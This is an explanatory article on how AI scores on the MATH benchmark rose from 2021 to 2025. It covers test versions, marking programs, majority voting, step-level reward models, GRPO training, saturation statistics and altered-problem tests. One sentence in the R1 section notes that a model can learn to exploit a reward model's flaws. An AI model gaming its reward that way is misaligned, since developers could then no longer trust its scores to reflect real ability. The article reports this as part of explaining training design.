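# How AI Scores on the MATH Benchmark Rose from GPT-3 to Reasoning Models

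## What does a MATH score measure, and how did the first models do?

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a given text, solves problems that take several steps of reasoning. A group based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in March 2021, when the best model they tried solved 6.9% of the test. By 2025 the leading models solved more than 95%, and some evaluators have stopped running the test because it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because they come from different selections of problems, instructions to the model and marking programs. Differences in marking alone can change a score by several points or, in bad cases, by tens of points.

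### The problems and the marking

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected the problems from contests such as the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which American students sit every year, and the AIME, a harder exam for those who do well in them. They assigned 7,500 problems to training and 5,000 to testing, and every problem comes with a full worked solution. Here is one of them, slightly reworded:

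> Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble, and three yellow marbles that look alike. How many different pairs of marbles can he choose?
>
> Answer: 7

Tom can take two yellow marbles (one way) or two marbles of different colours, chosen from four colours (six ways). Other problems have less tidy answers. One asks for the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. The answer is (1 − √2)/2.

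The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest students. The levels are relative to the subject, so a Level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a Level 3 precalculus problem. The dataset gives diagrams as drawing code instead of pictures, so text-only models can attempt geometry.

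Each reference solution in MATH gives its final answer inside a "boxed" command in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and a model has to produce the same kind of answer. A program compares the two answers as strings of characters, but it ignores spaces and units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. A MATH score is the percentage of problems on which the answers match, with no partial credit.

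A model's working therefore does not affect its score. In one example that Hendrycks and colleagues published, a model had to find the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive a and b with a > b and ab = 8. It wrote a chain of false inequalities but reached the correct answer, 8.

The opposite error, marking a correct answer wrong, has turned out to matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues expected their rules to cover nearly all the ways two answers can be equivalent, but later models wrote answers in forms that marking programs did not recognise. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public leaderboard that accepted an answer only if it followed a set phrase. When the company switched to a more tolerant program and re-marked 3,751 models, the average score on hard MATH problems rose by 4.66 points, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*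 (2025). Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek almost tripled their scores, because they usually put their answers in a box, which the old program could not read.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three programs marked the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, a small model by Alibaba. The first looked only for a line beginning "Answer:", as the prompt had requested, and marked 18.6% correct. The second also accepted answers written in a box and marked 78.2% correct. The third used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equal, so that 2√2 matched √8, and marked 96.4% correct.

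### Three versions of the test

The original test has 5,000 problems, but most scores since late 2024 come from a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which they trained a reward model (a model that scores solutions) on human judgements of individual steps. They were worried about over-fitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they added 4,500 of the test problems to the training set and tested on the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random.

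The 500 problems in MATH-500 have about the same mix of subjects and levels as the full test, so a model should on average score about the same on both. But chance affects scores more on the smaller test. For a model that solves half of such problems, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way on 500 problems and 1.4 points on 5,000. For a model that solves 95%, the margin on MATH-500 is still 1.9 points, or nine or ten problems. OpenAI, where Lightman and colleagues worked, also released their training data, which includes the other 4,500 problems from the original test. A model trained on that data can be fairly tested only on the remaining 500.

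The third version, MATH Level 5, is the 1,324 test problems at the highest level. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company adopted it for its leaderboard when older tests had become too easy. The research group Epoch AI also uses it. Scores on it are lower because it leaves out the easier problems. The model that held the 6.9% record in 2021 solved around 15% of the Level 1 problems and around 4% of those at Level 5.

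So a rise from one published score to the next can come from a change of test. OpenAI's *simple evals*, a widely used table of results, has a single MATH column that lists full-test scores for older models and MATH-500 scores for models from o1 onward. (o1, from 2024, was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning one that learns by trial and error to work at length before it answers.) Scores for the same model can also differ between tests that share the MATH-500 name. OpenAI's later model o3 has 97.8% in OpenAI's table, 99.2% on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, and 94.6% on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, for which Vals AI says it drew the 500 problems itself. The 4.6-point gap between the last two is larger than most gaps between leading models at this level.

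### Six students, twenty problems

To compare the scores with human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university computer science students 20 randomly chosen problems from the test set. The students had one hour and no calculator.

A student who did not like mathematics solved 8 of the 20 problems, one with mixed feelings solved 13, and two who liked mathematics solved 14 and 15. Two others solved 18 each. One of them had a perfect score on the AMC 10 and had qualified several times for the national olympiad, and the other had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist missed two problems because of arithmetic slips. Hendrycks and colleagues said that an expert with enough time should in theory reach 100%.

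The problems varied widely in difficulty. One asked only for the number other than 15 whose square is 225. Another asked for the minimum of √(58 − 42x) + √(149 − 140√(1 − x²)) for x between −1 and 1. A solver can avoid a long calculus exercise by noticing that the two roots are distances from a point on a circle to two fixed points. The minimum is the straight-line distance between those fixed points, √109.

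Later writers have often quoted the medallist's 90% as the level of a human expert, but the figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 problems. The standard error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 6.7 points here. Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the usual 1.96 standard errors either way, gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. The usual method would give 77% to 103%, though no score can exceed 100%. By Wilson's method, the student with 15 correct could have a true rate anywhere from 53% to 89%, so the test does not clearly separate that student from the medallist. The interval for the least keen student, who scored 40%, is 22% to 61%.

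Four of the six participants had co-written the paper and may have seen some of the problems while building the dataset. The other two were friends or acquaintances. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only a rough comparison and described it that way. Because of the one-hour time limit, the comparison measures speed and careful arithmetic as much as the ability to find a solution.

### The scores of 2021

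Hendrycks and colleagues tested two families of OpenAI models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020. They prepared the models by fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data, here the MATH training problems. Few-shot prompting involves no training. Instead, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the new problem.

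The GPT-2 models also had the advantage of training on AMPS, a collection of exercises, before fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues built AMPS for this purpose from over 100,000 problems on the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that they generated with the software Mathematica. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online interface, which did not allow training on that much data.

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Score on the full test |
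|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | few-shot prompting | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuning | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | few-shot prompting | 5.2% |

A GPT-2 model set the record of 6.9%, which is often wrongly credited to GPT-3. Model size is usually measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the GPT-2 model had less than a hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3, which scored 5.2%. The fine-tuned GPT-3's score is uncertain because the paper's text gives 5.2% and its table gives 5.6%. The 5.2% may be a slip, since it is also the score of the largest GPT-3.

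The GPT-3 scores also call for caution because the model had to answer without writing out its working. The prompt included eight problems with their correct answers but left out the solutions, which would have taken up too much space. The model could reply with at most 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is enough for an answer but not for the steps leading to it.

Writing out step-by-step working before the final answer, now called chain of thought, became central to later progress, but it did not help in 2021. When Hendrycks and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 write a full solution first, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They guessed that the model made mistakes early on that led the rest of the solution astray. Training on the reference solutions still helped a little, since the same model scored 6.3% rather than 6.9% when fine-tuned on answers alone. But even when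 a GPT-2 model was given the whole reference solution except the final answer, it answered correctly only about 40% of the time, which suggests that it followed little of what it read.

The researchers ran the written-solution experiment only on GPT-2. Their results don't show how GPT-3 would have done with worked examples and room to reply, so its 5.2% score is a poor guide to what it could do.

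### The 10^35 extrapolation

On most language tests of the time, larger models did reliably better, and many researchers expected further increases in size to solve the remaining tests. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this would not be practical for MATH. They estimated that, if the trend held, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, the score of their least keen student. They did not publish the calculation, but readers can reconstruct it from the GPT-2 scores.

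They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points. From 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a factor of 15, or 1.18 tenfold increases, and over that range the score rose by 1.5 points:

- Gain per tenfold increase: 1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.3 points
- Points still missing: 40 − 6.9 = 33.1
- Further tenfold increases: 33.1 / 1.275 ≈ 26 (with the unrounded gain)
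- Parameters: 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35

For comparison, the largest GPT-3 had fewer than 2 × 10^11.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on little data. The line is based on barely more than one tenfold increase in model size and extended over 26 more. Fitting it to all four GPT-2 scores, instead of only the first and last, changes the answer to about 10^36. Each score also has a margin of error. If we treat the first and last scores as independent samples of 5,000 problems, the 1.5-point gain is uncertain by about 0.9 points, and reaching 40% could take anywhere from 16 to 70 further tenfold increases. Even 16 was out of reach, so the practical conclusion still holds, and nobody was going to get to 40% by making the same kind of model bigger.

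The figure from Hendrycks and colleagues applies only if trends continue and nothing but model size changes. They concluded from it that large gains would need new algorithms from the wider research community, and did not predict that reaching 40% would take decades. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, after changes to the training data, the way the model produced its answers, and its size.

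## How did scores climb from 7% to above 80% before reasoning models?

Several changes raised the best MATH scores from 6.9% to above 80% between 2021 and 2024. Researchers trained models on more mathematical text, had them write out their working, sampled many solutions to each problem and chose one, and let the models run Python code. Most records combined several of these changes, but the papers usually give enough intermediate scores to separate their effects.

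### Minerva

Minerva is a mathematical version of PaLM, Google's general language model of 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued training the finished PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. About 17.5 billion tokens came from web pages with mathematical expressions and 21 billion from papers on the arXiv preprint server. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, point out that the usual programs for cleaning web text often delete the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning, which the Minerva team kept.

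The researchers put the same four training problems, with worked solutions, before every new problem. Minerva could write up to 512 tokens, which gave it room for a chain of thought, while GPT-3 had been limited to 20 in the 2021 test.

The last factor was majority voting. A model normally gives the solution it rates as most likely. With majority voting, it writes many solutions to the same problem, with some randomness in each, and submits the most common final answer. The 540-billion-parameter model generated 64 solutions per problem, and the two smaller models generated 256.

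| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the technical training added 24.8 points and voting added another 16.7. Size mattered less than the training data. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had over 60 times as many parameters. PaLM itself gained about 4 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 1.3 for GPT-2. At that rate, it would have needed about ten more tenfold increases to reach 50.3%. The largest Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, was trained on only 26 billion tokens of technical data, against 109 billion for the middle model, so a longer run might have raised its score.

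The jump from 6.9% to 50.3% was less sudden than it looks, because the published record was out of date. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the same test to davinci-002, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and it scored 19.1%.

Minerva's developers also looked for signs that the model had memorised the test. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved with the largest majorities among its sampled answers, searched the training web pages for similar text, and found none of the problems in the 250 closest matches. They then changed the wording or numbers in 20 solved problems, and accuracy did not clearly fall. These checks were small, but they make memorisation an unlikely explanation for a gain of this size.

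### When voting helps and when it fails

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to the marble problem from the previous section, 7, in 40% of its solutions. The other 60% contain slips and lead to six wrong answers, 10% each. A single solution is more likely to be wrong than right. But in 64 solutions, 7 gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer gets about 6, so the correct answer wins about 999 times in 1,000.

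Now suppose the model still reaches 7 in 40% of its solutions but makes the same mistake in another 50%. It treats the three yellow marbles as different from each other, counts all pairs of six marbles, and answers 15. In 64 solutions, 15 gets about 32 votes and 7 gets about 26. The correct answer now wins only about 20% of the time, compared with 40% for a single solution. With 256 solutions, the chance falls to about 5%.

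Voting therefore helps on problems where the model's most common answer is correct, even if that answer appears less than half the time. The benefit levels off once there are enough votes to identify the most common answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 votes gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from a much larger number.

### GPT-4's score depended on the prompt

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its MATH scores from that year, without code or voting, range from about 42% to 54%. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 42.2%. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists 42.5% for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and 50.4% from its own test of a prompt whose worked examples had many steps.

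Researchers raised GPT-4's score from 50.4% to 53.9% by asking it the same question again with its previous answer as a hint ("The answer is near to..."). They repeated this until two answers in a row agreed, which took 2.8 rounds on average, so the gain came partly from extra computation. The same method raised the score of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, from 34.1% to 36.5%.

Prompting thus moved GPT-4's score by almost 12 points, more than the gap between many rival models. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, *Gemini* (2023) reported that it scored 53.2%, against 52.9% for GPT-4, both with four examples in the prompt. That difference is well within the margin of error.

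A difference in training data also complicates comparisons between GPT-4 and Minerva. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that OpenAI mixed data from the MATH training set into GPT-4's training. The benchmark's rules allow this, but Google had not trained Minerva on those problems. It is hard to say how much this matters. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the MATH training set improved PaLM significantly but did not improve Minerva, which had already learned from a large amount of mathematics.

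### Reward models that check each step

Minerva's results had shown that models often found a correct solution but failed to choose it. The 62-billion-parameter model reached the right answer at least once in 256 tries on 84.5% of the problems, but majority voting picked it on only 43.4%. Some of the right answers came from faulty reasoning. After discounting those, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the model still solved more than 68% of the problems at least once.

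Lightman and colleagues tried to close this gap with a better way of choosing among solutions. They trained GPT-4 further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions so that it would write one step per line. They then had it write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Majority voting on these solutions scored 69.6%, and forecasters who followed MATH accepted this as the record in mid-2023.

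The alternative to voting was a reward model that judged every step. To train it, the researchers hired people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had wrong final answers but high ratings from the latest version of the reward model. Labels on them were especially informative because each solution contained at least one error that the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

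The reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90, but lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.18. In the marble example, a reward model that gave a low probability to steps with the mistake about yellow marbles could choose 7 even though most solutions gave 15.

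Voting scored 69.6% on MATH-500, and selecting the solution rated highest by a reward model trained on step-by-step labels scored 78.2%, or 43 more problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than voting. Because the two reward models had different training data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, and step-by-step labels again gave better results.

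Forecasters did not count 78.2% as a record because the reward model's training data included the other 4,500 test problems. The method also worked on 84 problems from AMC contests held after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's training data. Choosing from 100 solutions per problem, the reward model picked a correct one 53.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% for majority voting.

### GPT-4 with Python

According to Dyer and Gur-Ari, about half of Minerva's errors were calculation mistakes, and a computer can do those calculations for the model. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could write Python code, run it, and read the result before continuing. Zhou and colleagues tested it on MATH with three prompts. The first forbade code, the second allowed a single block of code, and the third set no limits on code.

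Letting the model run one block of code raised its score by 6.9 points over its score without code, and removing the limit on code use raised it further, to 69.7%. Without the limit, the model usually alternated between short pieces of code and ordinary reasoning, and it could revise its approach when the code failed or gave an implausible result. The benefit was largest on the harder problems.

Zhou and colleagues then added an instruction to check the answer with code. Each check ends in one of three states:

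- True: the model submits its answer.
- False: the model writes a new solution and checks again.
- Uncertain: the model has found no good way to check, and submits its answer anyway.

This raised the score to 73.5%. Number theory rose from 77.2% to 85.6%, probably because a program can test many whole-number answers directly, while geometry rose only from 53.4% to 54.0%. When the model was asked to verify its answer in plain language instead, it scored 69.3%, slightly below the 69.7% it got with no check. A model that rereads its solution can repeat the original mistake, but running code gives it new information.

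The final addition was a form of majority voting in which verified answers count for more. The score of a candidate answer a is

Score(a) = w_T × T(a) + w_U × U(a) + w_F × F(a)

where T(a), U(a) and F(a) are the numbers of solutions that gave the answer a and ended in the states True, Uncertain and False. The weights normally satisfy w_T > w_U > w_F, and with equal weights the method becomes ordinary majority voting.

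Suppose the weights are 1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain and 0.2 for False, and the model writes 16 solutions to the marble problem. Nine give 15, of which one is marked True, three Uncertain and five False. Seven give 7, of which five are marked True, one Uncertain and one False. Ordinary voting picks 15 by nine votes to seven. The weighted scores are 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 for 15 and 5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 5.7 for 7, so weighted voting picks the correct answer, 7. The weighting works only if the checks are reliable, and in practice about 96% of the answers marked True were correct.

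Weighted voting over 16 sampled solutions raised the score to 84.3%. Zhou and colleagues described this as a rise from 53.9%, but that figure is the GPT-4 score that Zheng and colleagues obtained with hints and without code. Switching to GPT-4 Code Interpreter accounts for 15.8 of the 30.4 points between the two scores, verification for just under 4, and sampling 16 solutions and voting for 10.8. The 15.8 points include the effects of both a model update and access to Python. The contests that MATH problems come from forbid calculators, and forecasters disagreed about whether scores with code should count as records.

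### Open mathematics models

Outside researchers could not download Minerva or GPT-4, or inspect their training data. Starting in 2023, several groups released mathematical models that anyone could run and described their methods in more detail.

In *Llemma* (2023), Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed Minerva's recipe with public data. They started from Code Llama, Meta's programming model, and continued its training on 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. This raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 12.2% to 25.0%. With majority voting over 256 answers, it reached 43.1%, nearly the same as the 62-billion-parameter Minerva.

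DeepSeek got a higher score from a much smaller model by collecting more mathematical web pages. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those in an existing mathematical collection and ran it over Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then looked for sites where the classifier had found many such pages, added other mathematical pages from those sites to its training examples, and repeated the search. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of these pages, code and other text scored 36.2%, above the 33.6% of a Minerva model 77 times its size.

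DeepSeekMath compared sources of training data by training copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different collections for the same number of tokens. The model trained on DeepSeekMath's own collection scored 13.6% on MATH, and the one trained on Llemma's collection scored 11.2%. A collection made up mostly of arXiv papers gave 3.3%, barely more than the 3.0% of a model with no mathematical training. Since arXiv papers made up half of Minerva's technical data, its gains may have come largely from the web pages in the other half, though Google did not test the two separately.

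Shao and colleagues next fine-tuned the 7-billion model on 776,000 problems with solutions, which raised its score to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from rewards, took it to 51.7%. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write 64 solutions to each problem and a reward model score them. Each solution's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

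and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If four solutions earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. An older method, PPO, needs a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

Alibaba's Qwen team combined all these techniques on a larger scale. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training collection of over a trillion tokens, including many problems and solutions written by earlier Qwen models. The team then fine-tuned the new models on solutions selected with the help of a reward model, and finished with GRPO. For this last stage, it kept only problems that a model solved in two to five of eight attempts, because the model had little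 left to learn from easier ones and harder ones were too difficult for it. The reward combined a check of the final answer with the reward model's score, so that every correct solution received a higher reward than every wrong one.

| Model | One solution | Majority voting | One solution with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 33.5% (256 votes) | 21.5% |
| Llemma 34B | 25.0% | 43.1% (256 votes) | 27.1% |
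| DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned | 46.8% | – | 57.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, after GRPO | 51.7% | 60.9% (64 votes) | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 75.8% | 80.3% (8 votes) | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 83.6% | 87.1% (8 votes) | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 85.9% | 88.6% (8 votes) | 88.1% |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The smallest Qwen model scored 75.8%, though it is about as large as the GPT-2 model that set the 6.9% record in 2021. The largest Qwen model reached 89.8%, or 92.9% with Python, when a reward model chose the best of eight solutions instead of voting. Voting added 18 points for Llemma 34B but less than 3 for the largest Qwen model. Part of the difference is that Qwen used 8 votes and Llemma used 256, but voting also has fewer errors to correct when a model is usually right the first time.

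All three groups either removed text that overlapped with the MATH test from their training data or searched the data for such text. Yang and colleagues also found that many of MATH's own training problems closely resemble its test problems. For example, one training problem is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is divided by 8, and one test problem is the same except that the divisor is 9. They removed such training problems too, although later work questioned whether Qwen models had seen the test in other ways.

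### General models in 2024

By mid-2024, general models were scoring about as well as specialised ones. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 81.1% of MATH with one solution per problem, no examples in the prompt and no code. Among open general models, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 69.0% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.7%. By the end of the year, Google reported 86.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder set of contest problems. In 2023, GPT-4 had needed Python and 16 solutions per problem to reach 84.3%.

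## How did reasoning models reach the ceiling, and what do scores there mean?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and reported a MATH score of 94.8%, compared with 60.3% for its general model GPT-4o. By April 2025, several models had passed 97%. At that level, a few faulty questions or lucky guesses can change the ranking. Researchers have also asked how much of a high score comes from memorization.

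### OpenAI's o1

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one failed. Its scores on contest problems rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI published few details of the training.

The announcement lists the test only as "MATH", but OpenAI's (2024) companion page on the smaller o1-mini identifies it as MATH-500. Each model had one attempt per problem and no examples in the prompt. The preview version of o1, available to users immediately, scored 85.5%, and o1-mini scored 90.0%.

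The 34.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 probably overstates the gain. OpenAI elsewhere lists 76.6% for GPT-4o on the full test. The subset and the full test are about equally hard, and chance could shift the score by only about four points either way, so most of the difference between GPT-4o's two scores must come from the prompt or the marking. Measured from 76.6%, o1 gained 18 points. The improvement is clearer on the harder AIME exam, where o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt each and GPT-4o solved roughly 10%.

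### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes how an experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained. The researchers started with a general model with 671 billion parameters and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. They trained it with GRPO, the method from DeepSeekMath, which makes a solution more likely if its reward is above its group's average. The model wrote a group of 16 solutions to each problem, and a program gave each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A second reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the right places.

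Suppose 2 of the 16 solutions to the marble problem end in the correct answer, 7. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct solution has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If 14 solutions are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.38. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

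DeepSeekMath had used a reward model to score solutions. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek instead used a program that compared each answer with a known one, because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws and a comparison leaves less to exploit. The program ignored the reasoning, so R1-Zero was free to find its own way of solving problems. During training, its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. Solutions could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later, compared with 512 for Minerva.

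R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, generating about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it finished with 95.9% on MATH-500. The text it had trained on before reinforcement learning contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this material helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

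R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the general model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1 solved 97.3% of the MATH-500 problems, only seven more than R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions written by R1, a technique called distillation. The distilled Qwen models scored 83.9% on MATH-500 with 1.5 billion parameters, 92.8% with 7 billion and 94.3% with 32 billion. DeepSeek did not train these small models with reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several attempts to add it under uniform conditions and found little or no statistically significant gain.

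### From 97% to other tests

The table shows the developers' own MATH-500 scores, without code or voting. OpenAI's figure for o1 is higher than the one in its announcement because it comes from a later table.

| Model | Release | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 97.3% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 97.8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 97.5% |

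Users of OpenAI's later reasoning models can choose how much effort the model spends on reasoning. More effort raises o3's score from 96.9% to 98.1%, a gain as large as the difference between some generations of models. OpenAI's general models from the same months scored far lower, with GPT-4.5 at 87.1% and GPT-4.1 at 82.1%.

OpenAI wrote in the o1 announcement that MATH scores no longer distinguished the best models. It put those scores in an appendix and discussed AIME instead. AIME has new problems every year, and every answer is a whole number, which makes marking simple. OpenAI stopped adding models to its public table of MATH scores in July 2025. When it released its open gpt-oss models the following month, its competition mathematics charts covered AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Four of the five models in those charts scored above 95% on both exams with tools, so AIME scores were also close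 to their ceiling less than a year after o1.

MATH-500 is still useful for weaker models. In October 2026 Liquid AI was using it to compare compressed versions of models, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. Compression can reduce accuracy, and a test on which the full model scores well is a reasonable way to check for this.

### Five problems per point

One point on MATH-500 is five problems. A model that scores 97% has solved 485, and the standard error is

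√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500) ≈ 0.0076, or about 0.8 points.

Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 95.1% to 98.2%, which includes every score in the table above. Repeated attempts make a score steadier but do not remove this uncertainty. Liquid AI has each model try every problem five times, which produces 2,500 answers but still covers only 500 problems.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. Their top five scores on MATH-500 range from 99.2% (o3) to 98.2% (GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4). To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error to get R, then calculate exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the test barely separates the top models.

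For MATH-500 the formula gives an index of 0.92, which falls in Akhtar and colleagues' highest category. But this result depends on their debatable decision to calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of problems, so that very large tests don't dominate the comparison. This treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 problems. With all 500, the index falls to 0.14, which they would label "low".

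Comparing the models directly avoids this choice. At one attempt per problem, o3's 99.2% means four misses and Claude Opus 4's 98.2% means nine. The best case for o3 is that Claude Opus 4 missed the same four problems and five more, so that all five disagreements favour o3. If the two models were equally good, five disagreements would still all go the same way about 6% of the time, like five coin tosses. Even the best case therefore falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance, so MATH-500 cannot reliably separate first place from fifth.

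### Faulty questions and faulty marking

Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark or its grading rather than the model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, and grading programs that reject correct answers because of their form. Reviewers for the study found one group of reference answers that were wrong because they treated percentage growth as linear.

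When models score near the ceiling, bad questions and labels can account for most of their remaining errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' errors by hand on a range of older tests, not including MATH. On eight of the fourteen tests in its comparison, bad questions or labels accounted for at least three-quarters of the errors. Models still made some simple mistakes after the researchers cleaned the tests.

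Since o3 missed only four problems in MATH-500, at most four can have a reference answer that a correct solution would fail to match, unless o3 made the same mistake as the answer key or had memorised the key. At that rate, the full test of 5,000 would have about 40 such problems.

Marking programs have caused larger errors. Hugging Face's leaderboard used a program that rejected 0.333333 when the reference answer was 1/3, and "k = 1" when the reference answer was 1. It also could not compare sets or matrices. After Hugging Face replaced the program, some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems.

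A solution can also reach the correct final answer through faulty steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) examined 500 model-written solutions to MATH problems that ended in the correct answer, and 94 (18.8%) contained an incorrect step. The share was 3.5% for easier grade-school problems and 51.8% for olympiad-level problems from a test called Omni-MATH. These solutions came from 2024 models, so the rate for current reasoning models may differ.

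### Altered problems

A model that has memorised a solution should struggle when the problem changes. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 Level 5 problems in two ways. In the simple version, the original method still works but gives a different answer. In the hard version, a small change in wording makes the original method fail. The models were not allowed to run code, because brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

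| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

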